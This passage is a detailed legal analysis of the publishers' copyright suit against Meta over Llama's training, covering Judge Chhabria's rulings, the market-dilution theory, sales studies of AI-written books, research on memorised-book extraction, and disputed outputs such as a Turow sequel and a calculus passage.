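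Meta accurately describes what Judge Alsup decided, but his broader remark suggests that he would have rejected Meta's defence of its downloads if he had been the judge in Kadrey. However, such a remark from another trial judge gave the authors weak support for an exceptional appeal.

The parties also disagreed about whether an appeal would save time. Meta objected that the authors had waited almost a year and that a Ninth Circuit appeal could take years. In July 2025, Meta had favoured an early appeal, provided that the rest of the case was paused. By June 2026, the authors no longer wanted a pause, and four related suits were going ahead anyway. Meta argued that an early appeal would now produce overlapping proceedings in two courts.

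Judge Chhabria refused permission on 8 July because he wanted the appeals court to receive the issue along with other cases in a "tidy package", Law360's *Kadrey et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc* reports. According to Chat GPT Is Eating the World, he wrote that Judge Alsup's opinion "makes a good point", and he did not defend his own ruling on the downloads.

That remark is encouraging for the publishers, whose first count concerns this kind of downloading. Because Kadrey does not bind them, they can ask Judge Chhabria to rule differently in their case without first obtaining a Ninth Circuit ruling. He has not promised to do so, and he could think their argument is good and still reject it. But the remark gives the publishers a reason to press the downloading count on its own.

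If the Ninth Circuit rules in another Meta case while the publishers' suit is still pending, its decision on the law will bind Judge Chhabria in their case too. The publishers could try to influence such an appeal with a friend-of-the-court brief, but they would not control the parties' arguments or the evidence before the judges.

### The timetable in California

Judge Chhabria set the first Meta trial for 3 May 2027. He had previously planned to begin jury selection on 24 May, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Chhabria sets same schedule as Enterpreneur Media v. Meta suit* (2026). The joint statement gives the earlier deadlines as of June 2026. They apply to the remaining claims in Kadrey and follow the schedule in Entrepreneur Media's case.

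| Date | Stage in Kadrey and Entrepreneur Media |
|---|---|
| 18 September 2026 | Opening expert reports |
| 16 October 2026 | Rebuttal expert reports |
| 30 October 2026 | Reply expert reports |
| 20 November 2026 | Expert discovery closes |
| 11 December 2026 | Plaintiffs' opening brief on summary judgment |
| 11 January 2027 | Meta's opening brief |
| 29 January 2027 | Plaintiffs' second brief |
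| 12 February 2027 | Meta's second brief |
| 25 February 2027 | Hearing on summary judgment |

The publishers could not have joined this schedule without major changes. The opening expert reports were due a week before Judge Castel ordered the transfer, and the publishers will need substantial expert evidence on market harm. Judge Chhabria will have to give them a separate timetable or delay the other cases. So far, he has moved the first trial to an earlier date.

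Going later could help the publishers. Meta told Judge Chhabria in June that plaintiffs in related cases were already pursuing the dilution theory. If those plaintiffs raise it at the February hearing, his ruling may show how much evidence of lost sales he requires and which expert methods he trusts. The publishers could then adjust their own evidence, if their deadlines have not passed. Meta would learn just as much, and could model its defence in the later cases on a successful one in the first.

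A settlement could change this order of events. In June, Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Kadrey v. Meta parties submit case statement for remaining claims* (2026) counted 16 parallel cases against Meta, including the publishers' suit and Hobbs, and the total has grown since. Facing that many claims gives Meta a reason to seek a single deal. But in the joint statement, Meta said it did not think settlement talks with the Kadrey authors would be productive at that time.

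## Market dilution: the argument the authors did not prove

Judge Chhabria expected market dilution to defeat fair use in many AI training cases, but the Kadrey authors never mentioned it in their complaint. The publishers mentioned it in theirs, which corrects one fault the U.S. Copyright Office noted when it described such harm as "insufficiently pleaded" in its summary of Kadrey. Proving the harm will be harder, because the publishers have to show how Meta's copying, rather than AI in general, affected their sales.

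### The argument step by step

1. Meta copied books to train Llama, and the books made Llama better at writing.
2. People can use Llama to produce competing works in bulk, with very little time or effort.
3. Readers choose some of those works instead of the books that Meta copied.
4. The fourth factor counts the lost sales as harm, even if the new works copy no text from the old ones.

The publishers need evidence for the first three steps. The last is a question of law on which judges disagree.

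In Campbell, the Supreme Court said that the only harm that matters under the fourth factor is substitution. A savage parody may ruin a song's sales, but that loss does not count, because the parody makes people dislike the song and does not take its place. Judge Chhabria thought dilution counted as substitution. If someone buys a machine-written romance instead of a human-written one, the machine-written book has replaced the other, even if the two have no sentence in common.

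Judge Chhabria also explained why market dilution had never decided a case before. Judges in copyright cases usually compare an original with a single later work. A novel that somewhat resembles another might take a few of its sales, but too few to matter. Earlier cases on digital tools, such as Google Books, involved products that could at most show people the original works, whereas a language model can generate millions of new ones. He therefore thought that a harm courts could once ignore had become highly relevant, and he cited the Supreme Court's instruction to take account of significant changes in technology.

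### Which works are most at risk

Judge Chhabria expected dilution to affect some authors more than others. People read a news article or a gardening guide mainly for clear and accurate information, which a model might supply. They choose a novel for its plot, characters, tone and style, and may care more about whether a person wrote it. He also expected famous authors to keep their readers, because those readers look for their books by name. In his example, AI-written mysteries probably wouldn't hurt Agatha Christie's sales, but they might stop the next Agatha Christie from selling enough books to keep writing.

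He thought readers would still want Robert Caro's *Master of the Senate*, but that lesser-known biographies of Lyndon Johnson would lose sales. He also considered typical romances and spy novels vulnerable. He was less sure about memoirs, because people read them for the person who wrote them.

This reasoning applies better to some of the plaintiffs' works than to others. Hachette's travel guides resemble the gardening book. Turow, the only individual author among the plaintiffs, is more like Agatha Christie, and a jury might doubt that his fans would settle for a machine-written legal thriller. Textbooks are hard to place because, although they are factual, a lecturer usually chooses the book, so students may have to buy it even if there are many cheap alternatives. It is also unclear whether anyone would cancel a subscription to The Lancet because Llama can write medical articles.

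### Harm from AI and harm from copying

A publisher could prove that AI-written books had reduced its sales and still lose. Judge Chhabria wrote that the proper comparison is with a world in which developers had not trained language models on copyrighted books, rather than a world without language models. A model trained only on books whose copyright had expired might also produce competing works, and Meta's copying would not have caused that competition.

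Suppose a textbook that sells 100,000 copies a year loses 10,000 sales to AI study guides. A model trained without copyrighted books would have written slightly worse guides and still taken 9,000 of those sales. Training on copyrighted books therefore caused only 1,000 of the 10,000 lost sales.

| Invented scenario | Sales lost to AI study guides | Copies sold |
|---|---|---|
| No language models | 0 | 100,000 |
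| Models trained without copyrighted books | 9,000 | 91,000 |
| Models trained on copyrighted books | 10,000 | 90,000 |

The harm is 100,000 − 90,000 = 10,000 copies, or 10% of sales, compared with a world without language models. Judge Chhabria instead compares with a world where models exist but had not learned from copyrighted books, which reduces the harm to 91,000 − 90,000 = 1,000 copies, or about 1%. A judge could easily decide that a 1% loss does not outweigh a highly transformative use.

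Judge Chhabria expected the real difference to be substantial. The Kadrey record had plenty of evidence that books improve a model's creativity and its ability to write at length, and he presumed that a model limited to public domain books would lag well behind. If the weaker model in the example had taken only 2,000 sales, the harm from copying would be 8,000 lost sales. But evidence that a model writes better does not show how many more books its users will sell. The publishers' experts will have to estimate how many sales the weaker model would have taken, even though nobody has built it.

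Market dilution could be especially difficult to prove for textbooks and guides. Judge Chhabria thought informative works were among the most exposed to AI competition, but copyrighted books may make the least difference to a model's ability to write such works, because it can learn calculus or the route of a hiking trail from other sources. Copyrighted novels probably contribute more to a model's ability to write fiction, but he thought many fiction readers would be less willing to switch to AI-generated books.

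The parties can also dispute what the alternative model would have been trained on. If Meta could still have used ordinary web pages, the alternative might have been nearly as good as Llama. The publishers allege that the web scrapes were also full of their works, so they will want the comparison to exclude those copies. Meta might argue that it would have bought licences and built the same Llama. In that case, the study guides would have taken the same 10,000 sales, and the publishers would have lost only their licence fees, which Judge Chhabria has said do not count as market harm.

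### The objections to dilution

Judge Alsup rejected the argument in Bartz, two days before Judge Chhabria accepted it. The Bartz authors feared an explosion of works competing with their own. He replied that teaching schoolchildren to write well could have the same result, and that the Copyright Act was not concerned with this kind of competition. The authors had not alleged that Anthropic's model gave its users infringing copies of their books, so he considered only competition.

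Judge Chhabria called the analogy "inapt" because even a very good teacher produces a limited number of authors, who then have to write their own books, whereas one person with a language model can generate countless books with little effort. This is a convincing answer about the amount of harm, but Judge Alsup's objection was that copyright law doesn't protect against this kind of harm. On that point, Judge Chhabria relied on the purpose of copyright. He reasoned that if copying makes a certain kind of book unprofitable, people will write fewer such books, whether or not the competing books repeat any text from the originals.

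Meta cited two video game cases, Sega v. Accolade and Sony v. Connectix, to argue that competition from non-infringing works is legitimate. Judge Chhabria answered that the competing products in those cases had not benefited from the creative expression in the copied code, whereas Llama writes better because it learned from authors' creative expression.

Meta can reply that much of what a model learns from a thriller, such as how to build suspense, is technique that copyright does not protect. Human novelists learn it from the same books. Judge Chhabria's distinction is reasonable, but Sega is binding on him, and a Ninth Circuit panel might read it more broadly than he did. The publishers could then lose on dilution even with excellent sales evidence.

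Some critics worry that the dilution theory could extend to uses that have nothing to do with AI. Authors Alliance warns in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Kang, 2026) that "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it". For instance, a publisher that copied hundreds of cookbooks to find out which recipes were popular might face a dilution claim when it published its own. Judge Chhabria would probably answer that a few new cookbooks could not dilute the market enough to matter, but he did not indicate how many competing works would be too many.

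Another problem is that copyright protects individual works, while dilution affects a whole genre, including books that the developer never copied. Suppose Meta had trained Llama on all the same works except the textbook in the invented example. The study guides would have been almost as good, and the textbook would still have lost nearly 10,000 sales. The same is true of almost any other book, so judges who tested books one at a time might never find that copying any of them had caused harm.

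Judge Chhabria considered the effect of training on copyrighted books in general. Campbell supports this approach, because the fourth fair use factor also covers the effect of widespread copying. But he expected the authors to show harm to their own markets. He asked whether AI-written books competed with Sarah Silverman's memoir, Matthew Klam's short stories or Rachel Louise Snyder's book on domestic violence. The publishers can therefore rely on the combined effect of all the copying, but they need evidence that it affected the kinds of work they sell.

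Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, has made this objection in New York litigation against OpenAI. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), he argues that individual rights are poorly suited to speculative harms to authors as a group. He also cites a 2026 paper by Zheng Dai and David Gifford on how often researchers cannot attribute the output of diffusion models, which are mostly used for images, to particular training examples.

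Sag's brief helps the publishers in one respect. Judge Chhabria had cited an earlier article by Sag as arguing that dilution does not count at all, but Sag now accepts that "indirect expressive substitution" may count in appropriate circumstances. This category seems narrower than dilution because it depends on a work's expression rather than its subject or genre. It might cover a machine-written novel that draws heavily on the expression of an existing series, but probably not an ordinary new guide to a national park that an existing guide already covers.

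### The Copyright Office's May 2025 report

The U.S. Copyright Office had endorsed the dilution theory in a report on generative AI training in May 2025, the month before Judge Chhabria ruled. The Office acknowledged that this was "uncharted territory", according to *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), but concluded that the Copyright Act's wording and aims supported considering such harm. The fourth factor refers to the "effect" of a use on the potential market, and does not require that effect to come from copied text.

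The Office was concerned that authors would face more competition for sales and that readers would have more trouble finding their books. It gave the example of thousands of AI-generated romances reducing sales of the human-written romances that developers had trained their models on.

The report gives the publishers an official source for their legal argument, but it doesn't help them much with the evidence, because its romance example is a prediction, not a measurement of sales. It also doesn't bind judges, who can follow it only as far as they find it persuasive. The Justice Department has since supported the developers, urging the judge in the OpenAI litigation on 4 September 2026 to find that AI training is fair use (Albanese, 2026, *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI*).

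### What the publishers allege about flooding

In *Elsevier Inc. v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2026), the publishers introduce their allegations of market flooding by quoting Judge Chhabria's description of a technology that can generate "literally millions of secondary works", and then the Copyright Office. Their own examples are uneven across the kinds of work they publish.

| Kind of work | What the publishers allege | What they still need to show |
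|---|---|---|
| Novels | A user generated a 100-chapter work of fiction from one prompt with Llama 3.1 | That readers choose such books over published novels |
| Textbooks | The same user claimed that Llama can write entire textbooks, and asked whether people would still need them | That students or lecturers use AI-written textbooks instead |
| Journal articles | The same user claimed that Llama can write entire scientific papers | That libraries or researchers spend less on journals as a result |
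| Travel guides | Llama wrote a guide to Watkins Glen, a state park, in the manner of Becky Lomax, a Hachette author | That such guides are on sale and take buyers from Hachette's |
| Self-help | A 2026 study of hundreds of Amazon titles in the "Success" category found that AI had probably written about three-quarters | That this affects the plaintiffs, whose sample works include no self-help books |
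| Children's books | No specific example of flooding | All the factual steps |

The publishers' allegations are most useful on whether Llama can write whole books, which Judge Chhabria said the authors had not established. The publishers rely on a user's boast for this, though they could easily test it themselves. They say much less about whether those books sell.

The publishers' examples of apparent flooding on Amazon don't clearly involve Llama. One writer published three books in three months and accidentally left in an instruction asking an AI system to imitate a named author. Another made a similar mistake and has published 171 books in seven years. The publishers don't say which AI system either writer used, and the second writer's seven years began well before Meta released the first Llama model in February 2023.

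The travel guide is a better example, because Llama produced it and it is the kind of informative work that Judge Chhabria thought vulnerable. Lomax has not written about Watkins Glen, so the guide did not replace one of her existing books, but the publishers argue that it would compete with one that she and Hachette might publish later. This is a sensible use of the fourth factor, which covers potential markets as well as existing ones. But the publishers rely too heavily on a sentence Llama generated, which said it had "devoured" Lomax's books. A model can generate a false account of its own training, so records of what Meta downloaded would be much better evidence.

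For textbooks and journals, the publishers rely more on outputs that replace particular works, such as a study guide to one textbook. They also list market flooding alongside word-for-word copies, summaries, imitations and unauthorised sequels, and call Llama "an infinite substitution machine". Judge Chhabria treated these kinds of harm separately, and the publishers' experts will have to do the same, because a sale lost to a copied chapter is not evidence of dilution.

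Batliner sees the complaint as a response to Judge Chhabria's criticism of the Kadrey authors. Its legal argument does answer that criticism, but the publishers have so far given no figure for sales lost to AI-written works.

### Research on sales and readers

The publishers could draw on research that did not exist when Judge Chhabria ruled. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied 14,419 novels, almost all self-published, that appeared as e-books on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. They chose the novels at random from those with some sales activity, in proportion to the number released in each genre. They ran the full text of each book through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a passage, then matched the books to daily sales records from one of the five largest US publishers.

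The researchers classed a book as having substantial AI text if Pangram flagged more than 25% of it. These books sold less than their numbers would suggest:

| AI text detected | Share of books | Share of sales | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

Meta could cite these figures to argue that readers prefer human writing. An earlier study by Reimers and Waldfogel, which Chakrabarty and colleagues describe, also supports this argument. It found that the number of new releases almost tripled after 2022, but that books flagged as AI-written received lower ratings and sold fewer copies.

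But weak average sales don't rule out dilution, because a very large number of poorly selling books can together take many sales. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample, the share of sales going to books with substantial AI text rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by the second quarter of 2026. A few of these books did very well, and the most successful sold 80,431 copies and brought in $643,000 before Amazon took its share.

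The researchers found that the number of books selling in a quarter had grown 19.2-fold by early 2026, while quarterly revenue had grown only 8.9-fold. Revenue per selling book therefore fell by slightly more than half. This could have happened without any AI-written books, because the sample contains only books published since January 2023. It starts with new releases and gradually includes more older books, which usually sell more slowly.

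A better test is to compare books at the same age. Chakrabarty and colleagues did this by counting each book's revenue from advance orders and its first 90 days on sale. Average revenue fell in six of eight genres between books released in 2023 and those released in 2025, and in seven of the eight among books with no detected AI text. The second result is the study's most important for the publishers because it shows that human-written books were earning less too, so the overall average did not fall merely because poorly selling AI books had joined the list.

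The one exception also fits the dilution argument. In fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, where AI text appeared last and spread least, revenue per book rose by 35% among books with no AI text. Chakrabarty and colleagues think this makes a general decline in the market an unlikely explanation. The evidence helps, but one group of genres is a weak control, because fantasy may have become more popular for other reasons. The researchers also accept that their study shows associations and does not prove cause.

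They also found that books with no AI text held about 88% of the top 25 sales positions where AI-written books were rarest, but only 63% where they were most common. This drop doesn't prove that human authors sold fewer copies, because if more of the available books contain AI text, more of the bestsellers probably will too. The drop was steeper in genres with more books on Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service, where books compete for the same subscribers.

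The study's greatest weakness is that it does not make Judge Chhabria's comparison. It compares books that contain AI text with books that don't, but it does not show how well the AI-written books would have sold if developers had trained their models without copyrighted books. It also does not identify which books were written with Llama.

The researchers found indirect evidence on that question by searching the bestselling books for rare phrases of at least five words, which appear in no more than five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in a huge sample of the web. These phrases covered 45.0% of the text in the top 50 books with substantial AI text, compared with 37.7% in the top 50 with none and only 19.1% in prize-winning literary fiction. Among the AI-written bestsellers, those with more of this language also earned more. This might suggest that learning from books helps AI-written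 novels sell. But the measure cannot show that a model took a phrase from any particular book, and the human-written bestsellers also used many such phrases.

The study also covers a different part of the market from the plaintiffs' main business. Macmillan's sample works include Sylvia Day's romance *One With You*, which may well compete with self-published romances, but the publishers would still have to show that readers move between the two. A court could learn almost nothing from the results about textbooks, journals or travel guides.

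Chakrabarty also worked on *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* and *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), which draw on a single experiment that tested whether readers like AI writing when they do not know its source. Three AI models and 28 writers with graduate training in creative writing wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 acclaimed authors. Then 159 people compared the passages.

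When the researchers gave the models only instructions and examples, expert readers preferred the human passages 82.7% of the time. After the researchers fine-tuned a model (trained it further) on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI passages 62% of the time. The median cost of fine-tuning and generating the text was $81 per author.

This is some of the best available evidence that training on copyrighted books makes AI writing more attractive to readers. But it is not the comparison Judge Chhabria asked for, because the models had learned from vast amounts of text before the experiment, and fine-tuning on one author differs from training on millions of books. Meta could add that it did not fine-tune Llama to imitate individual novelists, though it chose to release Llama in a form that anyone can download and fine-tune to do so.

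*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* disputes Judge Chhabria's assumption that well-known authors are fairly safe from market dilution. Its results suggest that a distinctive style offers little protection. But his point was that readers look for famous authors by name, and the experiment concealed the names. Someone who prefers an imitation of Turow in a blind test may still buy the book with Turow's name on the cover. The experiment also used passages of 450 words, which are much easier to write than a whole novel.

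### Dilution in other courts

The Third Circuit, the appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, ruled against the AI developer Ross Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Ross had used material derived from the headnotes in Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database, to develop a legal search tool. Headnotes are short summaries of the points of law in a case. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls the decision the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use.

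Groups that follow these cases disagree about the decision in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*. Madigan (2026) wrote for the Copyright Alliance, in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, that developers of generative AI have reason for concern. Authors Alliance, in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), criticised the court for doing "a disservice to fair use".

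The ruling helps the publishers because it shows that a product can fail the fair use test without reproducing the copied text for its customers. Ross's tool showed users judicial opinions, not the headnotes it had learned from. But Ross copied from one company to compete with that company's product, and the judges regarded the dispute as ordinary, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*. Dilution involves countless works that users create with Llama, most of which have no connection with any particular original. Ross is closer to another of the publishers' allegations, that Llama takes customers from the AI research tools that journal publishers sell.

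In California, Judge Eumi Lee is considering music publishers' claims that Anthropic trained its Claude models on song lyrics. At a hearing on 21 October 2026, she suggested that AI-generated "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Nine days later, she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output in dispute, Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports. Remarks at a hearing are a poor guide to a ruling, but her difficulty suggests that the publishers suing Meta should say clearly which Llama outputs copy their works and which only compete with them.

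The most closely watched case is the OpenAI litigation in New York, where authors and news organisations, including The New York Times, have sued over the training of OpenAI's models. Both sides have asked Judge Sidney Stein for summary judgment on fair use. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that he approved 56 friend-of-the-court briefs on 6 November 2026. Albanese had counted 52 a few days earlier, with 26 supporting the plaintiffs, 18 supporting the defendants and eight neutral.

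Dilution is one of the main disputes in those briefs. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reports that several of them attack it. Authors Alliance argues that it conflicts with copyright principles and precedent. Copyright Alliance (2026), on the other side, argues that even if AI training had a transformative purpose, that would not settle the fair use question. Market harm could then still decide the case.

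Judge Stein's ruling will not bind Judge Chhabria. If Judge Stein accepts the dilution theory, he will have to decide whether the plaintiffs' evidence is good enough, and the publishers could learn from his answer. If he rejects the theory as a matter of law, Meta will have another decision to cite alongside Bartz.

The plaintiffs in New York have already lost some of their evidence. Their expert Michael Lasinski had submitted a supplemental report, and they also planned to use a study of Amazon novels by Chakrabarty, another of their experts. OpenAI and its co-defendant Microsoft asked Judge Stein to exclude both, arguing that the plaintiffs' lawyers had funded the study. The lawyers' side and the study's authors denied this in sworn statements. The plaintiffs nevertheless told the judge on 2 October that they would no longer use the study, and he granted the motion four days later, according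 to PayAuthors' *Judge strikes the authors' supplemental expert report* (2026).

Judge Stein did not decide who had funded the study or whether its methods were sound. His order covers only two groups of authors in the OpenAI litigation, so the publishers can still offer the study to Judge Chhabria. Meta would almost certainly raise the funding dispute. It might also ask which large publisher supplied the sales records, since Hachette and Macmillan are both among the five largest. The publishers would be safer commissioning a study that uses their own sales figures and tests what Llama could have written without their books.

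## Substitute outputs and lost licence fees

The publishers also want to revive the two arguments on which the Kadrey plaintiffs mainly relied, direct substitution and lost licence fees. Judge Chhabria rejected the substitution argument for lack of evidence, so the publishers need new evidence to support it. He rejected the licence-fee argument as a matter of law, so they need a new legal argument to revive it.

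### The 50-token test in Kadrey

Judge Chhabria accepted that direct substitution would harm the market. If people could use Llama to generate significant portions of a book, or text similar enough to infringe its copyright, they would read that text instead. But he found that Llama could not do this with the authors' books.

Meta had given its models extra training to stop them repeating their training data. Its expert tested the models with adversarial prompts, which are designed to make them repeat that data, and none produced more than 50 tokens from the authors' books. According to Judge Chhabria, the authors' expert got 50 tokens in 60% of her tests, using the Llama model most prone to repetition. She conceded that Llama could not reproduce "any significant percentage" of the books.

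*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) equates fifty tokens with roughly 37 words. Judge Chhabria contrasted this with the Google Books case, which Google won even though its snippets could reveal up to 16% of a book. In a footnote he added two qualifications that could help the publishers. The first was that Google's snippets came from scattered places, and a continuous block of 16% would have raised "a very different question". The second was that a short passage can matter if it is the heart of the work. In Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises (1985), for example, the Supreme Court ruled against a magazine that had taken only about 300 words from Gerald Ford's unpublished memoir.

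Fifty tokens is also a standard length in research on memorisation. Scientists often ask a model for the next 50 tokens of a text and check whether they match the original, so the test cannot find a longer match. Judge Chhabria did not say how much text the experts had asked for. The publishers' experts should let the model continue for as long as it can.

### How researchers measure memorised books

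A model has memorised a passage if its parameters contain enough information to reproduce it. Researchers usually look for memorised text by extracting it, or getting the model to write it out. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) did this with 14 models whose parameters anyone can download, using 200 books from Books3. Half the books were a random sample. The other half included books by the Kadrey plaintiffs, along with popular and obscure titles.

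They tested each book in four steps:

1. Take a passage of 100 tokens and give the model the first 50.
2. Calculate the probability that the model would continue with exactly the next 50.
3. Count those 50 tokens as extracted if the probability is at least 0.1%, or one in a thousand.
4. Move forward ten characters and repeat until the end of the book.

The probability in the second step is the product of the probabilities of the 50 tokens, so it falls quickly. A model that gives every correct token a 90% chance has only a 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, chance of getting all 50 right. To reach the 0.1% threshold, it must give the correct tokens an average chance of about 87%, which is very unlikely unless it has memorised the passage. To check this, the researchers tested Llama on books published after its training, and only copyright notices and popular quotations reached the threshold.

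They then calculated how much of each book lay within at least one extracted passage. The results for Llama 3.1 70B, a version with 70 billion parameters, varied enormously:

| Book | Share extracted in 50-token pieces |
|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 96.3% |
| *The Alchemist* | 49.1% |
| *Beloved* | About 12.5% |
| *Sandman Slim*, by the plaintiff Richard Kadrey | Less than 0.4% |

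Most of the 200 books were closer to *Sandman Slim* than to *Harry Potter* in how much of their text the model had memorised. The model had memorised only about 0.6% of a random sample of passages from Books3. A developer can truthfully cite a low average like this even if its model has memorised a few books almost completely.

Cooper and colleagues also tried to recover *Harry Potter* as continuous text. They gave Llama 3.1 70B only the opening text, "Mr. and Mrs. D", and let it continue from its own output. It tended to stop at the end of a chapter, so they supplied the next chapter heading. The result was a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book.

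### Why the results differ from the Kadrey tests

The results don't really conflict for most of the Kadrey plaintiffs' books, because Cooper and colleagues also found very little memorised text in them. The main exception was *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates, one of the thirteen plaintiffs. With longer prompts, the researchers found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised most of it.

Part of the difference may come from the versions tested. Cooper and colleagues used models that only continue a text, while Meta's expert tested the extra training meant to prevent repetition. Meta could argue that its expert's test better represents what people see in its chatbot. But Meta also releases Llama for anyone to download, so the publishers can argue that the chatbot's safeguards are not the only thing that matters.

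The two tests also measured different things. The Kadrey experts reported how much text Llama produced, whereas Cooper and colleagues added up many short pieces. They had to prompt the model with the 50 tokens that precede each piece in the book, so a reader would need at least half the book to recover the rest. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that there are easier ways to pirate a book. A high percentage is therefore good evidence of memorisation but weak evidence of lost sales. The *Harry Potter* experiment is more damaging because it needed only a few characters of the book's text, but none of the plaintiffs publishes *Harry Potter*.

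*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) extends this work to commercial chatbots and reports extracting long parts of copyrighted books from four of them.

The publishers will have to choose their research carefully, because Meta could easily answer the headline figure in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*. That study fine-tuned commercial models and reported that they could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper (2026), whom prospective plaintiffs had asked about citing the study, considers the figure invalid. The study counted matches as short as five words and collected them from 100 attempts at each excerpt, so the models wrote about 100 times as much text as the book contained. The prompts were detailed summaries that could themselves contain phrases from the book. Cooper accepts that some longer matches, running to hundreds of words, were genuine.

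The publishers would do better to apply the 2025 method to their own 27 sample works, and then test how much continuous text an ordinary user could get from Llama. Without the second test, Meta can admit that Llama memorised a textbook but still deny that anyone would use Llama to read it.

### The outputs the publishers describe

The *Kadrey* plaintiffs relied only on short copied passages, but in *Elsevier Inc. v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, the publishers also describe summaries, imitations and sequels. Copyright law treats these differently because it protects expression but not facts, ideas or methods.

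| What Llama produced | Original work | How copyright treats it |
|---|---|---|
| A nearly identical continuation of a section | James Stewart's *Calculus* | Copied text, which infringes unless an exception such as fair use applies |
| A detailed outline with quotations | V.E. Schwab's *A Darker Shade of Magic* | A paraphrase, which may infringe if it follows the novel's expression closely |
| A ten-chapter sequel | Scott Turow's *Innocent* | New text, which may infringe by using Turow's characters and setting |
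| A study guide | Stephen Lucas's *The Art of Public Speaking* | May infringe if it follows the book's wording or original selection and order, but can use its ideas |
| A full-length scientific article | A paper by Man-Hai Liu and colleagues | Largely new text, which can use the same facts and methods |

The calculus passage is the best evidence of copying. The publishers gave Llama two short sentences from the textbook, and it continued with four paragraphs explaining what a function is. The last two, about 90 words in a row, match the book word for word and include Stewart's examples of the cost of posting an envelope and the movement of the ground in an earthquake. That is more than twice the 37 words that 50 tokens represent, so the publishers already have a better example than any in the Kadrey record.

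But the four paragraphs contain only about 200 words from a textbook of more than a thousand pages, and a student could not learn calculus from them. The publishers also do not say which version of Llama they used or how many attempts they made. They would have a much better case if Llama could reproduce whole sections, especially worked examples and exercises, which students often need for their homework.

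### Paraphrases, sequels and scientific papers

A close paraphrase can infringe even if it repeats few of the author's sentences. In Twin Peaks Productions v. Publications International (1993), the Second Circuit held that a book infringed by retelling episodes of a television series in detail. In October 2025, Judge Stein allowed a claim about outputs to proceed in the OpenAI litigation, finding that a jury could consider ChatGPT's summary of *A Game of Thrones* too similar to the novel. He did not decide whether the summary was fair use. Neither decision binds Judge Chhabria, but both support the publishers' argument that copying can infringe without being word for word.

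The outline of Schwab's novel is the publishers' clearest example of a paraphrase that might replace a sale. They told Llama they had no time to read or buy the book and asked for help preparing for a book club. Llama supplied the plot, characters and themes, along with what it presented as significant quotations. Some people probably use chatbots this way, but the publishers wrote this prompt themselves, and an outline does not replace a sale to someone who has already decided not to buy the book.

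Records of what people ask Meta's chatbot would be better evidence. In the OpenAI litigation, the plaintiffs obtained an order for 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. The publishers could seek similar records from Meta to find out how often people ask for summaries or chapters of their books.

The claim over the Turow sequel depends on another exclusive right, the right to prepare derivative works such as sequels and adaptations. Llama wrote nearly 5,000 words using Turow's characters Rusty Sabich, Sandy Stern and Tommy Molto, and his fictional Kindle County. Turow has a plausible claim that this infringes his copyright, but few readers seem likely to accept it in place of a novel. In the excerpt the publishers quote, Molto is Sabich's defence lawyer, although in Turow's book he is the prosecutor. An unauthorised sequel can still harm the market for authorised ones, but the publishers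 will need evidence that people want sequels of such low quality.

The scientific article raises a similar problem. The publishers asked Llama for a paper by Man-Hai Liu and colleagues on how icariin, a plant compound, affects mouse cartilage cells. Llama produced a full-length article with a similar structure and similar descriptions of its purpose and methods, but with made-up data and citations to papers that do not exist. Scientific papers usually follow a standard structure, and copyright does not protect an experimental method, so most of this article may not infringe. A model might produce a similar article from the title alone.

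The publishers call the article "junk science" but also say that it replaces the original. Both could be true if readers don't notice the errors. But the hospitals, universities and companies that subscribe to Elsevier's journals need real results, so they are unlikely to cancel their subscriptions because Llama can generate fake ones. The publishers have a similar difficulty with an article by C.U.M. Smith on consciousness and quantum physics. Llama's summary was 20 times as long as the article's abstract, but it described Smith as supporting a theory he had rejected.

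A study guide is a more convincing substitute. Textbook publishers already sell study aids, solutions manuals and practice questions, so they can argue that a free guide might reduce those sales. Llama's guide to *The Art of Public Speaking* summarised the requested chapters and, according to the publishers, followed the book's choice and order of topics and copied some of its expression. If the guide used only the book's advice on giving a speech, any lost sales would be closer to dilution than to substitution. The publishers will have to compare the texts in detail to show that the guide copied more than that advice.

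The publishers also say that Llama writes replacement chapters for textbooks, but their complaint includes no example of one. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) lists these chapters among the evidence of harm that the Kadrey plaintiffs did not have. A complaint does not have to contain all the evidence, but a complete chapter that closely followed a textbook would help the publishers more than any output they have described so far.

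### Why lost licence fees did not count

The Kadrey plaintiffs devoted most of their argument on market harm to the fees they might have received for AI training. Judge Chhabria thought this reasoning was circular. Suppose a developer trains on a novel without paying, and the novelist claims to have lost a $5,000 licence fee. The developer needed permission, and so owed the fee, only if the training was not fair use. A judge who counts the lost fee as evidence against fair use is therefore already assuming that the training was not fair use.

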